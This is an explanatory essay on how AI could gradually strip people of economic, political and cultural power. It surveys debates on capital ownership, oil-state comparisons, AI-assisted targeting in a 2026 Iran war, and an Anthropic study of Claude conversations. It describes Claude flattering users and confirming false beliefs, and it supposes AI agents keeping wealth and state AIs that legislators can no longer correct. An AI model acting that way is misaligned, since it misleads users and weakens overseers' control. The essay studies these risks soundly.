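Trammell is fairly relaxed about this problem. In a 2026 interview with Patel, he said that, excluding tiny companies, private firms make up well under 20% of the value of American companies, and that AI might make it easier for firms to go public. The economist Alex Imas, the other guest, thought the size of the problem would depend on who keeps the gains from AI. Electricity mostly benefited the businesses and households that used it, whereas social media companies kept much of the gain from social media. If AI is more like electricity, owning a broad index fund will be enough to share in the gains.

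Even so, founders, staff and early investors have usually made their largest gains before a company goes public. People also need money to buy shares, and 42% of Americans owned none in 2022.

Those who do own shares could lose them. Kulveit argues that property rights look solid in Britain and America only because the state enforces them, so people would depend more on the state. Davidson asks why that dependence would grow, since property already depends entirely on the state. Duvenaud answers that someone who loses their savings at 40 can rebuild them from their salary, but a pensioner who loses a pension might starve. If nobody earned wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and a single fraud or confiscation could permanently ruin a family.

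This is the most convincing of the replies. It shows why owning property would be less secure if people couldn't also work, although it doesn't show that they are likely to lose their property. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone some money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. That would stop people from spending their capital, but it wouldn't protect them from a government that changed its mind.

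### What happened to the aristocrats

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares human owners of capital to Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Factories and railways needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats should have been very well placed to benefit from industrialization. But within 100 to 200 years they had at most a minor role, and in many countries this happened without violence.

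Millidge thinks this happened partly because wealth took a new form. Farmland gave a steady return, while factories could grow far faster. Aristocrats could have sold land and bought shares in everything new, but much of the growth came from firms that didn't exist yet. Many of these firms started with a small loan and expanded using their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to invest.

The landlords also struggled to charge the newcomers enough. They knew what a field was worth to a farmer and could set the rent to take nearly all of the surplus, but they didn't know what it was worth to a mill owner, so he kept most of the gain. Millidge expects AI agents to benefit in the same way. Their lenders and investors won't know how much the agents could make, so the agents will keep some of it and invest it themselves.

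Even if the original owners lose only 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they will have lost half of it after 69 rounds. Millidge believes that existing owners usually capture less than half of the new value, so they could become unimportant within a few rounds.

But this works only if wealth flows in one direction. Suppose that in each round 1% of people's wealth passes to AIs, and 2% of the AIs' wealth comes back through taxes, rent and fees. The human share would settle at two-thirds, where the two flows are equal.

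The comparison is also weak because the aristocrats lost their position to other people, who wanted fortunes of their own and had a legal right to keep them. AIs have no comparable right to property today, so someone would have to give them one or let them hold wealth without it. A reader of the essay on LessWrong adds that aristocrats were individuals rather than a single body, and that some became industrialists and did very well.

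Millidge concedes part of this. He sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that are independent of people, and expects them to come from mistakes, malicious people or a slow drift towards more autonomy. He also thinks most people could become much richer, just as many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did. But over decades or centuries, most people would lose relative power.

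Others are more confident that humans will lose ownership. In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, Mowshowitz asks why we should assume that humans will keep most of the capital. One of Kulveit's co-authors, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, thinks the human share will more likely fall to roughly zero, and cites Millidge's argument as convincing. This view relies heavily on that argument, though Millidge himself doubts that there is much incentive to build the agents it requires.

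### Owning, directing and benefiting

Millidge also argues that owners don't have much control over what they own. Suppose a retired nurse has a pension from a fund that owns shares in a thousand companies. The fund's managers decide how to vote the shares, and the companies' executives decide what the companies do. The nurse receives money every month, but she directs nothing and couldn't name most of the companies. Millidge describes such a chain as full of middlemen taking a cut, with no control at all for the saver at the end.

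Now suppose AI replaces the fund managers and the executives. The fund still owns the shares, and the nurse's pension may even go up, but the people who used to make the decisions no longer do. The fund's trustees can dismiss an AI manager that performs badly, but if they can't follow its reasoning, they can only replace it with one that has better results.

Davidson's objection gives good reasons to think that people would keep owning wealth and benefiting from it, but weaker reasons to think they would keep directing it. He sees no reason for competition to make AIs the owners of capital, because an owner could compete just as well by letting their own AIs make as much money as possible with "0 oversight". That seems right, but an owner who does this has given up directing the wealth while it grows.

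Kulveit compares this kind of ownership to the King's position in Britain, where the tax office still collects taxes in his name, but he has no more say over the revenue than over the bills Parliament passes. Davidson would answer that an AI can serve its owner better than the tax office serves the King. If the AI does what its owner wants, handing over decisions could give the owner more effective control. This depends on how well the AI understands and follows the owner's wishes, and on whether the owner can tell if it does.

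Proposals for sharing out AI wealth also differ in how much control they give people. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank them:

- A universal basic income gives people cash, and they can influence companies only by voting for politicians.
- A sovereign wealth fund owns shares for the public, so the state can also influence companies as a shareholder.
- Universal basic capital gives people shares of their own, with dividends and perhaps votes.
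- At the far end, each person could also get a "kill switch" for some valuable piece of equipment, which would let them stop production much as workers do in a strike.

Trammell and Ho admit that the kill switch sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but the idea shows how much control ordinary shares fail to provide. Each of a hundred million small shareholders would have about as much say as the nurse unless they found a way to vote together. Trammell and Ho also warn against being too fatalistic about cash payments, since every rich country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour it doesn't value highly.

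### A made-up example

If people can own wealth without directing it, AI could come to direct most of the world's wealth without owning any. Here, wealth is AI-directed if AI decides how it is used and no person can in practice change that decision.

Suppose people direct 90% of the world's wealth and AI directs 10%. Human-directed wealth grows by 5% a year and AI-directed wealth by 7%. These numbers are invented, and they only illustrate how a small difference in growth adds up. After t years,

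human-directed share = 90 × 1.05ᵗ / (90 × 1.05ᵗ + 10 × 1.07ᵗ)

| Years | Human-directed wealth, compared with the start | Human-directed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 50 | 11 times | 78% |
| 100 | 132 times | 58% |
| 150 | 1,508 times | 35% |
| 200 | 17,293 times | 17% |

People lose their majority of the wealth after about 116 years, even though nobody takes anything from them and they get richer every year. If growth were faster, with the two kinds of wealth growing at 20% and 30% a year, this would happen after about 27 years.

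The result depends entirely on the gap between the growth rates. If both kinds of wealth grew at 5%, the human-directed share would stay at 90%. A 29% tax on the returns to AI-directed wealth would cut its growth from 7% to 5%, and Davidson's tax of over 50% would make it grow more slowly than human-directed wealth. So a tax could work without an extraordinary rate, provided the government was willing to impose it and could tell which wealth AI was really directing.

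The same arithmetic applies to rich and poor people. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the poorer 90% of American households already own only 7% of the shares held by households. If their holdings grew at 5% a year and those of the richest 10% grew at 7%, their portion would fall to about 1% in a century.

### Where would AI-directed wealth come from?

The simplest way for people to lose control is for the law to let AIs own property. In the interview with Patel, Trammell imagines a self-replicating space probe that the law recognises as "a person that owns itself". Companies made up entirely of AIs could have a similar effect. Davidson says he would want a human to be the ultimate owner unless there were strong evidence that such AIs share our goals.

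AI could also direct wealth that legally belongs to a trust or charity. Trammell and Patel expect rich people to make more use of arrangements that stop their heirs from spending the money, and think AI may be unusually good at sticking to a fixed policy. A founder could set up a foundation whose rules require an AI to reinvest nearly everything and can never be changed. Once the founder died, no living person would direct that wealth, even though the AI would only be following instructions. American foundations usually have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but they could still grow if returns were much higher.

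An AI might also use the wealth it manages for its own purposes. Davidson tries to make the strongest case for this by imagining a world so competitive that people have to use AIs that divert more than 99% of the value to things of no use to humans. Each person accepts this because refusing would leave them even further behind. He finds the scenario coherent but not very likely.

AI-directed wealth would grow faster than human-directed wealth only if AIs saved more, earned higher returns or paid less tax. Saving more is the most plausible, because the foundation's AI can reinvest almost everything, while people spend money on houses and holidays. Trammell argues in the interview that whoever never tires of having more capital will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth. Imas doubts that many people are like this, since rich people have usually wanted admiration and spent their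 money or given it away. Patel answers that a few exceptions would be enough, because their wealth would outgrow everyone else's. But those exceptions could just as easily be people as AIs.

It's harder to see why AIs would earn higher returns. Duvenaud suggests that AIs inside the most promising companies could copy themselves quickly to make the most of their position. Another commenter replies that people with the same access and their own AI help should do equally well. Davidson thinks the restrictions on investing would therefore favour the humans who are allowed to invest, at the expense of both AIs and other humans.

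Davidson's argument that competition would leave AIs with nothing to save also has a gap. A critic in the same discussion says that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow. Competition pushes down profits, but some companies still earn more than their costs, for example because they are larger than their rivals, and use the surplus to expand. The critic also expects AIs to be as hard to tax as companies, because AIs could disguise their own consumption as business spending.

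### Most people or everyone?

The arguments give much stronger support for most people losing control than for everyone losing it. Most people could lose it through existing trends. They own few shares and depend on wages, while rich investors have access to better opportunities. Given Albrecht's objections, this might stop short of the extreme, but most people would still have much less economic power than they do now.

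For everyone to lose control, there would also have to be a lot of AI-directed wealth, and it would have to grow faster than the fortunes of the richest people for a long time. The richest people would have good AI advice and strong reasons to stop this, and a few of them could agree on a response more easily than millions of people could. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power while AI does what people want is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He formed that view after a couple of days with the paper and calls his notes very rough.

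One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that even powerful people might accept a bad bargain, such as being rich for a hundred years and then letting their AI do as it pleases. Some might, especially if their rivals had already done so. But only people who still had something to trade could make that choice. The nurse with the pension would have nothing to trade, so she would have to hope that the owners, or a government able to tax them, kept paying her.

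## Would governments still answer to citizens they no longer need?

Someone with nothing to trade, like the retired nurse, can still hope that her government will look after her. Governments have had practical reasons to look after their citizens. They depend on taxes on people's work and spending, and they need people to staff schools and ministries and to fight in serious wars.

The sociologist Charles Tilly thought that rulers' need for money and soldiers to fight their wars did much to shape European states. Rulers couldn't get enough of either by force alone, so they bargained with their subjects, who got parliaments and, over time, rights in return for taxes and service.

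Weapons affected the bargain too. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give the example of iron replacing bronze. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could have it, and they dominated the battlefield in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Armies of foot soldiers replaced the charioteers, and economic inequality fell. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho mentions a later case, Japan's samurai, who were no match for peasant conscripts with rifles. In both cases a new weapon made ordinary people more useful to rulers, but armed drones that need no crew could make them less useful.

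If a state gets its money from AI companies and relies on machines for defense, it has less reason to answer to its citizens. But needing people can't be the only reason governments answer to them. The United States stopped conscripting soldiers in 1973 without taking the vote from anyone. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who neither work nor fight. Still, those countries have always depended on a large working population, most of whom expect to be pensioners one day. No modern state has governed a population it hardly needs. The closest examples are countries whose governments get most of their money from oil.

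### What happens in oil states

A government with plenty of oil can pay its bills without collecting much tax from its people. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine attribute it mainly to incentives. A new school doesn't bring the ruler more oil money, so he spends on the wells, the roads to the port and the guards instead.

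Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker than it looks. The country has more than $24 trillion worth of minerals, and about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But those minerals are still in the ground, so they bring in no revenue, and the country has been through decades of war.

Drago and Laine cite a more informative comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each kept the same autocrat for decades afterwards. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor.

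Oil income alone can't explain such different results. Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to enrich themselves and neglect everyone else unless they fear losing power. Oman's sultan had reason to fear that, because he came to power during a rebellion in the south. He had to keep his people from joining the rebels, even though he didn't need their taxes. So people can get schools and clinics from a ruler who has no use for their work, as long as they can threaten him.

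Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until then, but afterwards many governments took control of the oil and received the money themselves. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from money that goes straight to the rulers, and AI might do more damage to politics in a country whose government owns or closely controls the AI companies than in one where the profits are spread among many shareholders.

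Norway is the best-known counterexample. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and has saved over $1.7 trillion in a public fund, more than $300,000 per Norwegian. When it found oil, it already had a stable democracy, working courts and an honest civil service. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided this decline.

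This is encouraging for today's democracies, since they would face AI with their institutions already in place. But Norway has always needed its citizens. About 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people still run its hospitals, army and oil platforms. Its history shows that a good democracy can survive a huge windfall, which is easier than surviving when the state no longer needs its citizens' work.

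### How AI differs from oil

Drago and Laine call the same problem, with AI in place of oil, the "intelligence curse". Once governments and companies can get what they want from AI, they lose their incentive to invest in people.

They expect this to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so a country like Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. AI gives a government less reason to do this, because it doesn't run out and keeps getting better. An oil state also needs officials, soldiers and engineers, but advanced AI and robots could do those jobs too.

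Tax figures would give some warning that governments were becoming less dependent on their citizens. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of the rest came from people's pay and spending. If company taxes grew twentyfold because of AI and everything else stayed the same, companies would supply 72% of revenue, close to the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil. Citizens would be paying as much as before, but if they all refused, the government would still have more than twice its present budget.

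Even if parents in such a country still wanted human teachers, Drago and Laine doubt that schools would be funded, because the government would no longer benefit from educating future workers. Voters could insist on schools anyway. The argument is therefore strongest where elections are already weak, or if citizens' loss of bargaining power gradually weakens them.

Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time but think incentives usually win in the end, partly because states compete. A country that spends its AI revenue on its people might fall behind one that spends it on more AI. How far behind depends on how much it spends on them. If the economy grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would take only 1% of output. A rival would gain little by saving that 1%, so competition alone seems unlikely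 to force a rich state to let its people starve. It could more easily push a state to ignore its people's wishes when fulfilling them would be expensive.

### Why the powerful made concessions

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is more pessimistic, although he assumes only human-level AI, together with capable robots. He begins with the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's explanation of democracy, which holds that European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some of their wealth and power because they feared riots and strikes. Unrest put the elites in physical danger and stopped their factories.

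AI could reduce both dangers. A strike doesn't stop a factory that has no workers, and surveillance makes riots harder to organise. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced it. He also expects AI to provide virtual worlds so absorbing that many people lose interest in protesting.

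The power to strike might pass to AI companies. If a country's offices, hospitals and power stations all ran on AI from a few foreign firms, those firms could bring the country to a halt by cutting off access. Cheap AI that anyone could run would remove most of this threat. But Carvalho points out that it wouldn't restore the need for workers, so elites would still have less reason to support democracy.

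He also describes how the rich could escape taxation. Today a family that owns a car factory sells cars and uses the profits to pay for food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. The state taxes the profits, the wages and the purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food, make its clothes and look after its house, it lives as well as before without buying or selling anything. The state then has no profits, wages or purchases to tax.

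A family probably couldn't go that far, because robots need chips, and making chips takes suppliers all over the world. Carvalho suggests that rich families might trade only with each other, but a strong enough government could tax that trade. A government could also tax the land and the factory directly.

At the extreme, Carvalho imagines elites leaving most people to fend for themselves, or worse, because it takes less energy to run a robot than to keep a servant. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome. He thinks it could happen without anyone planning it. Governments would relax rules to help their AI companies compete, then depend on those companies for revenue and security, and each step would look reasonable at the time.

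### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

A state also depends on people to carry out its orders, and they sometimes refuse. The technologist Jordan Ezra Fisher calls this restraint an implicit guardrail and lists dozens of examples in *Liberty by Design* (2025). Employees resign or tell a journalist what their company is doing. Police officers ignore minor offences. Soldiers are usually unwilling to shoot civilians from their own country, so a general who wants to seize power can't be sure the troops will obey.

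Fisher's most famous example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computers showed incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Fisher says he refused to launch nuclear weapons, but nobody had ordered him to launch any. What Petrov actually did is more relevant to AI, because his job was to judge whether the machine was right.

An illegal order is more likely to be carried out if it needs fewer people. Suppose a president gives one that needs the help of 100 people, each with a 2% chance of refusing or leaking it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If machines do most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance rises to about 90%. In practice, people watch what their colleagues do, so one refusal may lead to many, or everyone may obey because nobody wants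 to be the first to refuse.

Dictators also need loyal helpers, but the most capable people often refuse to serve them, so they make do with less capable ones. An obedient AI could remove this difficulty by being both loyal and competent.

Soldiers and officials cannot always be relied on to refuse abusive orders. Chinese soldiers fired on civilians in Beijing in 1989, and officials in many countries have helped carry out atrocities. But laws depend on some of them being willing to refuse. A court ruling against a president has an effect only because officials follow the ruling rather than the president.

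This form of dependence could disappear well before the economy stops needing workers. A government would only have to automate its army, police and central offices, which employ a small part of the population. Most citizens might still have good jobs and pay plenty of tax. Their work would give them some leverage, since a general strike would hurt, but the government would no longer need people to break it.

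### Did kings lose their power quietly?

Citizens might keep the vote through all of this, but a legal right may be worth nothing once the reasons for respecting it are gone. Kulveit doubts that formal power will continue to give people real power, and he again uses the British monarchy as a comparison.

A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that kings lost their power through force and the fear of it, not through a smooth, subtle process. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after they defied Parliament. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up most of their remaining power because they had seen what could happen if they didn't. The reader thinks the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which is much closer to the usual takeover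 story.

Another reader says that kings also lost their usefulness. Medieval kings depended on powerful nobles, who tolerated them because a royal court could settle disputes that might otherwise have led to war. When kings later gained nearly absolute power, that reason for having a king disappeared.

Force clearly mattered, but it doesn't explain everything that followed. In 1834 William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government, as he was entitled to do, and put Robert Peel in charge. But Peel failed to win a majority in the next election, kept losing votes in the Commons and resigned within months. No British monarch has dismissed a government since. Nobody had to threaten William's life, because by then a government couldn't function without the support of the Commons, and the King's right to choose one gave him little power. This episode fits Kulveit's account well, although it came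 after two centuries in which revolt had been a real possibility.

The reader's version of history makes it less likely that rulers would lose power to AI without noticing, but it is more worrying for ordinary citizens. If kings shared power because their subjects could revolt, then democracy exists partly because of that threat, and automated armies and police would weaken the threat. Drago and Laine make the same point about Oman. They doubt that people could win a welfare state by threatening revolt once a government has cheap autonomous drones and can detect nearly every plot. They add that a ruler who gave in could change his mind later.

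### A few people in charge, or nobody?

Davidson largely agrees that governments could stop answering to most people. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he objects, as he did about wealth, that a few people would remain in charge, commanding the drones and receiving the taxes.

He asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power in practice. Like the richest owners, they would have good AI advice and be few enough to reach an agreement. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them good reasons to keep it. Competition between them would have to be extremely fierce before they preferred losing everything to making a deal.

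Kulveit replies that nobody controls a large state in the way this assumes, and that the person at the top is often closer to a servant of the institution than its owner. The political writer Benjamin Studebaker argues similarly in *Against Elite Theory* that officials in general have their powers only as long as they use them on behalf of the organisation, which can discipline or dismiss them if they don't.

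Kulveit thinks the answer depends on whom a government's AI would obey. An AI that served the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, so officials and citizens would resist it. A government would therefore more likely build AI that serves the state as an institution, following its laws and procedures whoever is in office. But such an AI would also have good grounds to refuse a president who wanted to change course in a way the procedures didn't allow. Kulveit expects that, over time, the people in office would only rubber-stamp its decisions.

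An AI that refuses improper orders from the president is a good protection against a coup, and it could partly replace the check provided by soldiers and officials who might have refused those orders. But giving the AI more power to refuse also gives people less control over it.

Davidson asks why the people in office wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people. The first question is harder to answer, because a legislature that can still rewrite the rules is still in charge, even if it never meets the AI's staff or reads its files. Kulveit's outcome requires legislators to also lose that ability, perhaps because they can't understand the rules without the AI's help, or because any change would leave the country weaker than its rivals.

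Rule by a few people therefore seems the more likely result, at least at first. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that such states could be more stable and more totalitarian than any before them. Because the rulers would depend on AI for nearly everything, they would need fewer further steps to lose control too.

### Choosing targets in the Iran war

Armed forces have already handed some of this work to AI. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 using Palantir's intelligence and command software, the Maven Smart System. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

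A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from that rate how carefully anyone checked them, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war. If 100 officers had shared the work equally, each would have had ten targets and more than two hours per target. But former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as intended and that the people using it might be unable to keep up.

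On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person made the final decision.

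Bloomberg also described an unpublished Pentagon review of the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's report. The headline is misleading, because the investigators reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as well as too much reliance on AI. Erfan says the cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians. If so, the military had removed some of the people most likely to object while it was speeding up the choice of targets.

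The companies have said little that would establish what role AI played in the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

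Even if a person did approve the strike, we still wouldn't know how much that person decided. An officer who studies a recommendation and sometimes rejects it is in control, but one who approves nearly everything for lack of time is in much the same position as a monarch signing bills. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how often officers rejected Maven's suggestions and how long they spent on each one.

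Trump ordered the attack and commanders chose to rely on the software, so AI was not running the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that these systems mainly generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with winning. Christiano described this kind of human mistake, in which people pursue what they can count.

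American voters could also still punish their leaders for the war. O'Connor reports that Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the midterm elections on 3 November. Voters could do this without knowing how the military chose its targets, but only after eight months of war.

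## Could people come to want, or be unable to avoid, leaving decisions to AI?

Voters can punish a government only for things they dislike and can find out about. If they came to like leaving decisions to AI, they would have no reason to use their votes to stop it. If they lost the skills to manage without it, they might be unable to stop even if they wanted to.

### Ideas that outlast their followers

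The Shakers, a Christian sect that grew in the United States in the early nineteenth century, believed in hard work, equality of the sexes and complete celibacy. They had several thousand members at their peak. But because they had no children, they depended on converts and adopted orphans, and only a handful of Shakers remain. Their belief in celibacy nearly died out without anyone having to refute it, because too few new people took it up.

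Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of limit has kept cultures from becoming even more harmful. They describe culture as evolving, since beliefs, habits and stories vary and the ones people copy more survive. Some spread because they are useful, such as recipes, money and ways of settling disputes. Others spread like parasites, by exploiting people's weaknesses. Both kinds have always needed people to carry them. A community whose beliefs badly weakened it tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the beliefs usually disappeared with it. This didn't prevent wars or genocides, but it made it hard for an idea to keep harming its followers indefinitely.

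AI could weaken the limit by doing the work that human hosts used to do. Today, a cult that told its members to give up their jobs and friends would soon run short of money and recruiters. If AI wrote its sermons, befriended lonely people online and managed its investments, the cult could keep growing while its members' lives fell apart, even if the AI didn't believe the sermons or want power.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change. Companies already test many versions of an advertisement to see which one people click on most, and AI could do the same with political stories or moral arguments. People took decades to become wary of spam and social media, and they might have much less time to learn to resist whatever comes next.

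In a minor case from early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began calling itself Sydney and behaving in a moody, sometimes hostile way. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This did little harm, and people did most of the spreading. Developers also learned to suppress the behaviour, so people can still remove a pattern they notice and dislike.

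People have good reasons to let AI into their culture. A chatbot can offer nearly unlimited patience at any hour, which few people get from anyone they know. Once enough people use AI, the rest may have little choice but to use it too. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with a court. If most news, entertainment and conversation passed through AI, someone who refused to use it would miss much of what their friends were talking about.

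Human culture might even thrive while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues point to the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whom have better tools for making and sharing their art than ever, but little influence over the culture of the countries they live in.

### A change that hides itself

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that cultural disempowerment is harder to detect than the loss of a job because culture shapes what people want. If AI gradually changed people's values, they would want different things and wouldn't feel that they had lost anything.

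Sahoo calls this "memetic capture", after "meme" in its older sense of an idea that spreads by copying. It happens when AI takes over so much of the making, choosing, spreading and questioning of ideas that culture no longer mainly serves people, and they can't tell. Suppose a man reads articles that one AI wrote and another picked for him, then discusses them with an AI companion instead of his brother. Each step saves him time or trouble, but other people's experience now shapes his beliefs only through what the AIs learned in training.

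If Sahoo is right, elections, boycotts and public consultations are poor protection because they depend on people objecting. But the theory is hard to test, since complaints about AI's influence suggest a problem, but so could their absence, if people have been captured. Values have also changed enormously without AI. As Kulveit and colleagues note, the modern Western belief in individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures, and most people who hold it don't think of themselves as captured.

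Sahoo proposes an index to measure people's part in culture directly. It would combine the share of popular works made by people, the share of choices about what to show that are made by people, how much people talk to each other rather than to AI, and how varied the resulting culture is. The index would reveal a decline even if nobody had complained about it, but not whether people's new values were worse than their old ones.

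### Would people copy those who flourish?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agrees that culture becomes more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people productive. But he expects people to remain the audience, even if AI makes nearly everything they watch and read. Producers will have to please them as long as people have most of the money. He expects some people to become addicted to AI entertainment, but they will visibly do badly and lose status. Others will choose things that help them flourish, and the next generation will copy them. He adds that an ideology favouring human extinction would have to overcome a strong instinct to stay alive.

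Kulveit replies that this treats people's preferences as if they came from outside culture. Economists often assume this for convenience, but culture largely forms what consumers want, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence what people will pay for. He also doubts that money protects people much from this influence. His example is Elon Musk, who he says has picked up ideas from anonymous accounts run by people with less than a ten-millionth of his wealth.

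Davidson answers that people will own the AIs that produce culture and so will still control what shapes their preferences. He also thinks ideas that were bad for Musk have generally reduced Musk's influence, as he would expect if culture still selected against harmful beliefs. The ownership argument is weaker than it sounds, because owners who only want the largest audience may leave the content to the AI.

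Another reader of Davidson's post uses Voltaire as an example. French aristocrats read him even though he attacked their privileges, because few defenders of those privileges were nearly as witty. AI could make witty writing cheap to produce. If people who favoured human control paid for only 1% of the AIs writing articles and jokes, their material might still be about as entertaining as everyone else's, and readers could choose the message they preferred. This is a good reason to think that the side with the larger budget wouldn't automatically win, but it doesn't explain where readers' preferences would come from.

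Copying successful people also protects against some changes much better than others. It should work against an addiction that ruins someone within a year, but if leaving decisions to AI makes people richer, Davidson's mechanism will spread the habit. Suppose two sisters start similar businesses. One lets AI choose her suppliers, staff and investments, while the other makes these choices herself and earns half as much. Their children will probably copy the first sister.

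Davidson also imagines how culture could go badly wrong. In his scenario, people prefer AI that flatters them and justifies what they are already doing, so companies gradually stop selling AI that says unwelcome things. It becomes respectable to think only of the near future and to believe that AI deserves to succeed humanity. He found this scenario more convincing than he expected, but still thinks change on that scale is unlikely. Researchers can already test one part of it by checking whether people like AI more when it flatters them or makes their decisions.

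### What people already leave to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the paper with Kulveit.

Under one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or lead her to put economic needs ahead of wildlife when that isn't what she cares about. Or she might ask it to write her comment to the planners, then send the comment even though she doesn't agree with it.

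A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human graders, over 95% of its grades were within one level of theirs. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

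| What AI might distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in several parts of life, to AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

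Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Users usually asked Claude to tell them whether their partner was manipulative, who was right in an argument or exactly what to text back. Some asked again at each step, and many sent Claude's words unchanged. Claude rarely made things up. More often, it agreed too readily with what the user already suspected.

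Some conversations showed signs that the potential harm had occurred. In about 1 in 2,100, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In about 1 in 5,600, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

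### People liked it at the time

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. People were talking to Claude more about personal subjects, but the share also rose within those subjects. The cause could still be a change in who gave ratings. For example, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may report them, so emotional conversations would make up more of the sample.

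Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or relied on judgements that weren't their own. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

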